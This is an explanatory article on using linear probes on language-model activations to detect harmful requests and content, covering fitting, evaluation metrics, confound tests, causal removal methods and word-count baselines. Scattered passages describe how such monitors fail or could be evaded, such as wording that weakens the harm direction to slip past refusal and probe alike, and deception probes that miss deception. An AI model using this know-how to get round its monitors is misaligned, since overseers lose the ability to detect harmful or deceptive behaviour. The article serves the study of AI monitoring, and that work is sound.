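# Which Kinds of Harm Linear Probes Can Read from a Language Model's Activations

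## What it means for a harm to be readable from activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that scores a neural network's internal state for some property, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a request seeks help with a crime. Researchers began building probes for language in the mid-2010s to find out what networks had learned about grammar. AI companies now use them as safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that check a model's output for harmful content as the model generates it, and Google describes related monitors in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

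How well a linear probe can read a harm from activations depends on the harm. Hateful language often uses distinctive words. But a request for a medical record may be proper or improper depending on who sends it, and a false claim can look exactly like a true one. A probe that scores well on any of these may be detecting the harm itself, or only the words, topic or dataset associated with it.

### From text to activations

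A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and uses 2,880 numbers per token. Other open models have a similar structure. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token for Llama 8B, and 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token for Llama 70B.

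Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector, so the vector at layer ℓ is a running sum:

h(ℓ) = starting vector + everything that attention and the MLPs have added in layers 1 to ℓ

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only through it and whatever one layer writes stays there until another removes it. The activations are the vectors in this stream, one for each token at each layer. The activation at the last token of a message can carry some information from the whole conversation so far, along with facts the model learned in training.

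### The probe and how to fit it

A linear probe computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses one such probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm.

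To fit a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model and records the activations, without changing the model. Logistic regression then adjusts w and b step by step to raise the probability the probe assigns to the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means method instead computes w directly, as the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average of the harmless ones. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) computes w this way and uses logistic regression only to choose b.

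Suppose a model had activations of just two numbers. Harmful intent adds 2 to the first number, and each step up in technical vocabulary adds 2 to both. Six requests then look like this:

| Request | Activation | Difference of means: w = (2, 0), b = −8 | Logistic regression: w = (4, −4), b = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | (3, 1) | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Harmful, somewhat technical | (5, 3) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
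| Harmful, very technical | (7, 5) | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Harmless, plain | (1, 1) | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, somewhat technical | (3, 3) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, very technical | (5, 5) | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The harmful requests average (5, 3) and the harmless ones (3, 3), which gives w = (2, 0), exactly the direction in which harmful intent moves the activation. But vocabulary also changes the first number, so with a threshold of 0.5 this probe misses the plain harmful request and flags the very technical harmless one. Logistic regression converges toward weights in the ratio 1 to −1, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of vocabulary. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction in which activations move a "pattern" and the direction from which a concept is easiest to read a "filter".

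If we remove the plain harmful request and the very technical harmless one from the training data, the remaining harmful examples are more technical on average than the harmless ones. The difference of means becomes (4, 2), and logistic regression with little or no penalty produces a boundary that depends only on the first number. Both probes classify the four remaining examples correctly but misclassify the two removed requests. The formula doesn't prevent this, so researchers also test probes trained on random labels and classifiers that receive only the words.

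With real activations, the choice of fitting method often matters little. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means on medical questions in four models. The two methods had almost identical average AUROCs (explained below), at 0.721 and 0.724 respectively, though the difference of means did better by 0.07 on one style of text. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also reports similar accuracy for the two methods on true and false statements, but finds that the directions from the difference of means have more influence on the model's output.

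A message has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining many activations into one score, which researchers call pooling. Suppose a harmless sentence of five tokens contains one alarming word, and the values of w·h + b are −2, −1, 5, −2 and −2. With a threshold of zero, the last token's value (−2) and the average (−0.4) don't flag the sentence, but the maximum (5) does. The highest average over any three neighbouring tokens is about 0.7, which barely flags it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares all of these rules. Anthropic averages over a sliding window because one stray token could otherwise flag a whole text. Google's attention probes pass the activations through a small non-linear network and then use them to determine how much each token counts, so they are not linear probes in the strict sense.

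### Why a property might lie along a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its strong form covers every concept a model represents, while its weak form covers only some. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

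The way models are built gives one reason to expect linear probes to work. Each part of a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, and so does the final step, which scores candidates for the next token. Information that these steps can use directly has to be in the same place from one text to the next. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that any feature a model decodes through a linear map occupies a fixed subspace, whatever the context. They also trained a small model on modular division with a non-linear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, except in runs where the model happened to represent the numbers in a circle. But the theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it doesn't establish whether "harmful"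 is such a feature.

The strong form has well-established counterexamples. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list days of the week, which some models place on a circle, and numbers in addition problems, which lie on a spiral. Their most useful example for designing a harm monitor is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Both sets of labels carried the same information about the board, but only the second matched how the model represented it. A developer's definition of "harassment" could also fail to match the model's representation. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation makes sense only for a stated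 model, layer, feature and dataset.

Models probably represent many more concepts than they have dimensions (this is called superposition), so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. A probe for one concept will also respond slightly to concepts with overlapping directions, just as the first number in the example above partly reflected vocabulary.

### What "linear" rules out

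A weighted sum can't separate some harmful cases from harmless ones, even when the numbers it adds up determine which is which. Suppose Ann and Ben can each ask for a medical record. Let the first number be 0 if Ann asks and 1 if Ben does, and let the second be 0 if the record is Ann's and 1 if it is Ben's. Asking for one's own record, (0, 0) or (1, 1), is harmless, and asking for the other person's, (0, 1) or (1, 0), is a privacy violation. To flag both violations, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. To pass both harmless cases, b and w₁ + w₂ + b must be negative, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be negative. It can't be both, so no choice of weights works.

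A linear probe can therefore detect the mismatch only if the model has already compared the asker with the owner and represented the result along a separate direction. Linear probes are useful partly because of this limitation. A large non-linear probe could make the comparison itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about what the model computes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes more generally that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that later steps can easily use.

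Because the probe is linear, it also takes little compute to run. On Llama 8B it has 4,096 weights and one constant, and the model already computes the activations. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that copying out one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request.

### Ranking well and catching much

Most papers on probes report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) notes that AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are. That helps in comparing probes, but an operator has to choose a threshold, and AUROC does not show how many false alarms that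 threshold will produce. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate takes this into account. It is the share of harmful examples that score above a threshold that, say, 1% of harmless examples also exceed.

Take 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, and two probes.

- Probe A ranks 90 of the harmful messages above every harmless one and puts the other 10 in the middle of the harmless pile. Its AUROC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.950.
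- Probe B ranks 20 harmful messages above every harmless one and puts the other 80 just below the 60 top-scoring harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.94 = 0.952.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten harmless messages score above the threshold. Probe A then catches 90% of the harmful messages and probe B catches 20%, although B has the higher AUROC. Even A could be burdensome in use, because given a million harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, it would catch 90 of the harmful ones and raise 10,000 false alarms.

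Gao's measurements show the same gap on real data. On a set of high-stakes requests, a classifier based on words had an AUROC of 0.940 and an activation probe had 0.945, but with thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, the classifier caught 38% and the probe 50%. In a test of an AI agent exposed to planted instructions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. When up to ten attempts were grouped into each case, it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. By Gao's formula, a developer also needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to certify a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, and 299 for a 1% rate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one dataset failed on another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

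### Wording, context and facts about the world

Different harms take different information to recognize. The wording is often enough to identify a slur or an explicit threat. Other cases depend on context. "What was Maria's diagnosis?" is a routine question from Maria's doctor but a violation of her privacy from her employer. Others depend on factual knowledge. "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every hour" is worded like ordinary dosing instructions, and only someone who knows the safe daily limit can tell that it is dangerous. Many real cases involve a mix of wording, context and knowledge. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) finds that false alarms came mostly from mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings and third-person accounts of a crisis, all of which share vocabulary with the posts the probe was meant to find.

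Wording is the easiest of these for a linear probe to read. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that linear probes can recover a token's identity from the earliest layers with high accuracy. Context has to reach the probed token through attention, and the model often has to combine several pieces of it, as with Ann and Ben. A fact about the world has to come from the model's training, and even a fact the model has learned may not be represented linearly. Lee and colleagues cite work in which the relation between a country and its capital was linear but that between a company and its chief executive was not, although the models had learned both well.

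Some failures would affect any monitor. Activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so they add no information for an ideal judge who has the whole text. Gao calls this the information ceiling. If nothing in the conversation indicates whether the doctor or the employer is asking, neither a probe nor a second language model reading the same conversation can determine which it is. The ceiling applies only when both monitors have the same material. A probe on a model that has read a patient's file may outperform a text monitor that receives only the last message, but that advantage comes from the file, not from using activations.

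Real judges of text fall far short of the ideal one, so a probe can be useful even though it cannot exceed that ceiling. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) observes that a language model's representations contain the same information as the sentence, yet are much more useful to the systems that work with them. A linear probe is limited by its single weighted sum and by what the model has computed by the chosen layer. Any probe, linear or not, is also limited to facts that the monitored model has learned, whereas a text monitor can use other facts and may be able to look things up. So when a text monitor catches a dangerous dose that a linear probe misses, the text was sufficient, and the remaining question is whether the model lacked the relevant fact or held it in a form the probe could not read.

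## How to tell whether a probe reads harm or something else

A probe for harmful requests can score well on new examples without detecting harm. It may instead have memorised which words carried which label, learned the topics that its training data happened to pair with harm, or computed the answer from information that the model had never combined. Researchers who probed language models for grammar faced the same ambiguity, and many of the tests below come from their work between 2019 and 2022. Some of these tests need changes before they can be used on probes for harm.

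### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation at each word and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and attached it to that word wherever it appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A language model has no reason to represent these tags. A probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag from training. The measure is then a subtraction:

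selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model released in 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the non-linear one could have got most of its score by memorising. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the real tags stayed almost the same, at 97.2%, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

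Li, Cotterell and Sachan found a problem with this reasoning in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). If only the probe can solve a control task, its control accuracy should not depend on the model underneath. They ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. With random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. The trained model's activations had therefore contributed to control accuracy, probably by making it easier to tell which word the probe was given. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the model's activations clearly identify individual words. The ranking of the two probes still holds, since the linear probe was also worse at learning real tags from the random model (38.8% against 47.9%).

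Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This is a problem for harm, because harm labels usually apply to whole requests. A probe can reuse a word's memorised label at test time because words recur, but most requests appear only once. If every request had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new requests, and control accuracy would be at chance for both weak and powerful probes.

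One way round this is to attach the random labels to something that does recur. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a second run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer came out right. A linear probe predicted the outcome from the activation alone, with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. But activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by reading position. They trained two kinds of control probe to check:

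- For the first, every position in the reasoning had one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by reading position. The average AUROC was 0.615.
- For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its success rate but the label no longer depended on anything else. The average AUROC was 0.552.

The selectivities were 0.221 and 0.284, so the probe was reading much more than position. But the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B failed this check on a causal judgement task, where it had an AUROC of 0.524 and did slightly worse than its first control.

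The second control would also work for harm, with topic in place of position. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of requests about chemistry and cooking, and 80% of the chemistry requests are harmful but only 20% of the cooking ones. A probe that reads only topic has an AUROC of 0.80. This is the 64% chance that a random harmful request is about chemistry and a random harmless one is about cooking, plus half of the 32% chance that both share a topic. If each request were given a separate random label, the probe's AUROC would be about 0.5, so its selectivity would be 0.30. If the developer instead shuffles the real labels within each topic, the probe's AUROC on the shuffled labels is still 0.80, so its selectivity is zero.

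The example also shows why ordinary selectivity is weak evidence that a probe reads harm. Randomising the labels breaks their link with topic and phrasing as well as with harm, so a probe that relies entirely on topic fails the control task and scores as highly selective. Shuffling labels within topics fixes this for topic, but the developer has to think of every other cue separately.

### How much the probe computes for itself

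In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters on final-layer activations from Llama 3.1 8B. On three public datasets of harmful and harmless text, its F1 scores were 99% (WildJailbreak), 83% (BeaverTails) and 84% (AEGIS 2.0). F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that are flagged. They conclude that the model holds safety information in "linearly separable form".

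Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because they report no linear probe. A linear probe on the same activations would have 4,097 parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than their network. A network with hidden layers could learn to compare the person asking for a medical record with the record's owner, which a weighted sum can't do, as in the example of Ann and Ben. We therefore can't tell from an F1 score of 99% whether harm is linearly readable. Training a linear probe on the same activations would have settled this for these datasets. Khatri and colleagues also trained and tested on parts of the same dataset each time, used only the plain requests in WildJailbreak, and included no text baseline, so their network may have relied heavily on wording to reach 99%.

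The conclusion may still be partly right, since linear probes do well on many datasets of this kind. Someone who only wants a working monitor may also not care how much of the computation happens in the probe, and Khatri and colleagues' network ran in under a millisecond. But extra capacity also lets a probe combine surface cues. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the non-linear probe often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suggest that the larger probe had learned separate signs that a word is a name and that it is plural, and then combined them.

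Researchers have disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. According to Belinkov, some want the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold, while others prefer simple probes because they show what is easy to extract. As a compromise, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This count rises with both the probe's errors and its complexity.

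A linear probe's own accuracy is the relevant evidence that a harm is linearly readable, but a non-linear probe is a useful comparison. If the non-linear probe does much better on the same data, the activations may hold information that a weighted sum misses. Hewitt and Liang found such a gap when they probed for which word in a sentence each word depends on. The simpler probe reached 89.0% accuracy, and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%. But the second probe's control accuracy was 93.0%, higher than its accuracy on the real task, so even this gap is uncertain evidence that the simpler probe missed information.

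### Text baselines

A text baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples as the probe, but with only the words as input. The simplest kind counts words and short phrases. More capable ones use a small language model to turn each text into a vector. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that it reads more than the words, although it may. On Gao's high-stakes requests, for example, the probe and the baseline had almost the same AUROC.

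Good baselines need test data in which a request's wording suggests a different label than its meaning does. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) built such data to study what a request requires of an AI agent, and the design applies directly to harm. The paper labels each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world, which gives eight classes. One of its misleading requests mentions a report called "Current Stock", gives the number of USB-C cables in it, and then asks for that number. The report's name suggests a live inventory lookup, but the request already contains the answer.

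They trained linear probes on four models and three text baselines on the same 1,600 requests, and counted a prediction as correct only if all three answers were right. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Ordinary requests (920) | Misleading requests (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Counts that also include parts of words | 86.0% | 35.9% |
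| Sentence vectors from a small language model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Random guessing would score 12.5%. On ordinary requests, a baseline that used only word counts achieved most of the probes' 94% score, so that score alone shows little about what the probes read. On the misleading requests, the probes still scored more than 20 points above every baseline, and results were similar for the other three models (58% to 62%). The probes were therefore using information that these baselines could not extract.

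But the probes' error rate also rose from 6% to 40%, so they depended considerably on wording. They were least accurate, at 67%, on whether a request needs calculation. Word counts scored 44% on that question, which is below chance, as expected when the wording suggests the wrong label. The probes were most accurate, at 97%, on whether a request changes anything in the world. The labels for that question followed the wording most closely, because Choo and colleagues based them on the request's explicit verbs. "Find a hotel" counts as read-only even if the user obviously means to book one.

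The gap between the probes and the baselines is partly built in, because Choo and colleagues chose requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which lowers the scores for word counts. The probes' own 60% is therefore more informative than the gap. All three baselines also extract far less from text than Llama does. A large text classifier trained on the same examples might close much of the gap without access to Llama's activations. A probe that beats a baseline gets more out of the text than that baseline does, but it may not be reading the intended property.

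They also asked each model to classify the ordinary requests in words, after four worked examples. Llama got 68% right, against 94% for the probes on its own activations. The probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, so some of the difference probably comes from their having learned the labelling scheme better, rather than from knowledge that the model has but can't express.

### Matched pairs

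A developer can also try to remove surface cues from the data by using matched pairs, which are harmful and harmless texts that share topic and form. For example, the harmless question "How do I open the padlock on my shed without the key?" could be paired with "How do I open the padlock on my neighbour's shed without the key?" A probe that reads only topic gives both questions the same score, so over many pairs it does no better than chance.

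Pairs help in training too. Write the activation for the harmless member of pair i as tᵢ, which reflects its topic and form, and the activation for the harmful member as tᵢ + v, where v is what harm adds. The difference of means is then

average of (tᵢ + v) − average of tᵢ = v

whatever the topics are. In the six-request example, this worked until removing two requests upset the mix of plain and technical language. Matching guarantees the balance.

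Choo and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to families of eight requests. They generated 210 scenarios in 25 domains, such as different kinds of business, with one request per scenario for each of the eight classes, so a probe could not infer the class from the domain or scenario. They kept each family in the same part of the data, so that no probe was trained on one member and tested on another, and they reserved five domains for testing.

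The two texts in a matched pair still differ in wording, and a probe can learn that difference instead of harm. In the padlock example, it could simply detect the word "neighbour's". If a language model writes every harmless member by adding "for a novel I'm writing", a probe can score perfectly by finding that phrase. Matched data therefore also need a text baseline and several ways of turning a harmless text into a harmful one. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their families can't rule out every stylistic shortcut.

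For some harms, a harmful example and its harmless counterpart can't be closely matched in wording. The requests in the Ann and Ben example match perfectly because only the person asking changes. But a harmless counterpart to an explicit threat has to use different words, since the words are most of what makes it a threat. A probe that reads wording may then be reading the harm, and matching the wording would remove what the probe is supposed to find.

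### Two harmless datasets

Developers often take harmful and harmless examples from different sources, which may differ in length, style and subject. A simple way to test whether a probe has learned to tell sources apart is to measure how well it separates two harmless datasets. A probe that detects only harm should score an AUROC close to 0.5 on this test.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) with two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.

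| What the probe separates | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful from harmless requests, same benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| One harmless dataset from another | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless datasets apart than at finding harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it is substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe did detect harm on a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. But it also responded strongly to the source, as its AUROC of 0.792 on harmless data shows, and a developer who looked only at the first row would have missed this.

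Responding to a prompt's source causes a probe to raise false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. With this threshold, the middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests and 15% of another set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

An AUROC above 0.5 in this test isn't always a fault. If one dataset contains innocent questions about poisons and the other asks for cake recipes, a probe that responds to degrees of risk will separate them, and arguably should. But the two datasets shouldn't be so similar that any probe would pass. The most useful pair is equally innocent but otherwise differs in the same ways as the probe's harmful and harmless training data, such as in source and length.

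### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

All the tests so far compare the probe's scores with labels, so they don't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A model's activations could encode whether a request is harmful even if removing that information would leave the output unchanged.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting information and watching what happened. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed its direction w from every activation h:

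new h = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Once that direction is removed, the probe can no longer detect the property. But a second probe may find it along another direction, so the researchers kept training probes and removing the directions they found until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well the model, BERT (a 2018 model that predicts words from their context), still predicted words. For comparison, they also tested it after removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% in this setting, where it could also see the word it was predicting.

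| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
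| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could read where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the removal hurt. The result for part of speech is convincing evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing random directions hurt much less. The result for grammatical relations is weak, since removing any 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations leaves only 30. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did.

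Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) came to a similar conclusion by controlling the training data. As Belinkov describes it, they gave a linguistic property the same value in every training example, so tracking it could not help a model. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it used the information the probe had found. Whether a model uses a readable property therefore has to be tested case by case.

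### Why removal is hard to interpret

Deleting one property without affecting others is difficult. In the six-request example, logistic regression reads harm along the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction turns the harmful activations (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5) into (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6), and leaves the harmless ones at (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). A new probe can still classify four of the six correctly, so the procedure removes (1, 1) as well, and every activation becomes (0, 0). This deletes all the information about vocabulary along with the information about harm, so if the model then behaves differently, nobody can tell which loss caused the change.

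The problem arises because the probe in this example gives weight to the second number only to cancel the effect of vocabulary. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows more generally that a trained probe can give some weight to features other than the intended concept, even in a setting designed to be as favourable as possible to learning that concept alone. Any method that deletes what such a probe reads will also delete part of those other features.

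Elazar and colleagues checked whether removing a property also removed other information. After the removal, they gave the model the property back as an explicit label and retrained its last step. Accuracy returned to or near its original level for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing those had also removed other information.

Newer methods try to remove information more precisely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) keeps the logic of the test but replaces the repeated probes with one of these two methods. Mean projection removes the direction between the two class averages. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves the second numbers 1, 3 and 5 in both groups, so a single step removes harm and leaves vocabulary intact. LEACE computes the smallest change that leaves every linear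 probe at chance. But the precision of mean projection depends on the data. With the two requests missing, the difference of means was (4, 2), and removing that direction would take out some vocabulary again.

Barez and colleagues pair amnesic probing, which deletes information to test whether the model needs it, with activation patching, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. In patching, a researcher runs the model on a text that has the property and on one that lacks it, then copies the component along the probe's direction from the first run into the second. If the model starts to treat the second text like the first, for example by refusing a harmless request, the direction can cause the behaviour. The two tests can give different results because a large enough change along a direction may alter a model's output even when the model doesn't normally rely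 on that direction.

### Does a monitor need causal use?

There is evidence that information a model uses is a more dependable signal. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.955. When they changed the currency format, which has no bearing on the answer, the AUROC fell to 0.627.

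Their alternative finds the part of the activations that carries the key intermediate result, here whether the price is within the limits. It then copies that part into runs on other prompts and checks whether the answer changes as it should. This method's score fell from 0.907 to 0.856 under the same change, and it did best of the methods they compared in eight of ten distribution shifts.

Part of the advantage came from the method and part from the choice of activations. An ordinary linear probe trained on the causally important activations fell to 0.693 in the price task, somewhat better than the 0.627. In the task closest to a safety behaviour of the five, the model had to follow an instruction to withhold information about Harry Potter. Probes on the causal activations and on the last token scored nearly the same there (0.828 and 0.830 with longer prompts, 0.650 and 0.648 with rephrased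 ones), perhaps because the causal information was at the last token. The approach also requires a researcher to know roughly how the model solves the task, and nobody knows that for judging harm.

Huang and colleagues predicted the model's own success, and the causes of an answer naturally help to predict whether it succeeds. Harmfulness, however, is a property of the request. A model that has not been trained to refuse may represent that a message asks for help with a burglary and still help. A probe that reads this representation is a good monitor, even though deleting the representation would not change the output. BERT, for example, encodes phrase boundaries that it does not use, and a linear probe can read them well.

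A monitor for harmful requests could be at a disadvantage if its probe reads the same direction in the activations that the model uses to decide whether to refuse. An attacker who finds wording that weakens the harm signal along that direction would get past both the refusal and the probe. A probe that reads a different signal of harm might still catch the request.

Showing that a model uses a direction doesn't establish what a probe on it reads, either. Suppose a model refuses questions about how to kill a frozen computer program because they contain the word "kill". The direction behind those refusals affects the model's behavior, but it responds to a word rather than to harm. A probe on that direction would pass every deletion and patching test and still flag the same innocent questions.

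On balance, a probe that monitors what users write needs a correlation with harm that holds on the data it will be used on. Evidence that the model itself uses the probe's direction is a reason to expect this, but testing the probe on matched pairs and on data from new sources is more direct. Causal evidence matters more when the developer also wants to use the direction to change the model's behaviour, or when the probe is meant to detect something the model is doing, such as deceiving its user. Without that evidence, a deception probe could score well by picking up on situations in which models tend to deceive, and miss deception in other situations.

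## Hateful, violent and self-harm content

Hateful messages, threats and posts about self-harm often contain words that are rare elsewhere. Linear probes should therefore detect this content easily, but so should a text baseline that uses only the words. A high probe score means little until we compare it with the baseline's score.

### What word counts can detect

The simplest text baselines count how often each word occurs in a text, scale down the counts of common words such as "the", and learn a weight for each word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* notes that these baselines are the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but use word counts instead of activations.

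Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained a classifier of this kind on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), 0.90 on toxic messages and 0.83 on sentiment (telling positive from negative texts). Linear probes on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on all three. Using activations therefore improved AUROC by about 0.14 on sentiment and 0.07 on toxicity, but did not improve it on jailbreaks.

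Word counts do worse on sentiment because words like "not" change the effect of other words. Suppose a classifier has weights g for "good", d for "bad" and n for "not", plus a constant b, and treats a total above zero as positive. Classifying "good" and "bad" correctly requires g + b > 0 and d + b < 0, so g > d. Classifying "not good" and "not bad" correctly requires n + g + b < 0 and n + d + b > 0, so d > g. No weights satisfy both. Counting "not bad" as a unit solves this example but doesn't handle "not at all bad". But a slur makes a message more likely to be toxic in almost any context, so adding up weights works well for toxicity.

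Jailbreaks are even easier to detect from word counts because people reuse the same phrases. Lee and Kondor took their examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. Every jailbreak in the test data contained at least one of the 50 words that best predicted the label. With only 25 labelled training examples, word counts had an average AUROC of 0.84 on jailbreaks, compared with 0.67 on toxicity.

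The words a detector relies on may have little to do with harm. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines a detector based on word counts in a model's answers rather than in the user's prompts. The detector relied on phrases such as "start by" and "the following", which are typical of any set of instructions, and missed harmful answers that lacked them. Toxicity is different because an insulting word is often part of the harm.

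Lee and Kondor also tested how well the probe works without the usual vocabulary cues. In one test, they removed every example containing any of the 50 most predictive words. In another, they selected positive and negative examples with similar vocabulary. The probe was at a disadvantage in this comparison because they trained it on Qwen 2.5 7B and transferred it to Qwen 2.5 3B without using any labels from the smaller model.

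| Task | Method | Standard test | Without the top 50 words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Transferred probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | Word counts | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
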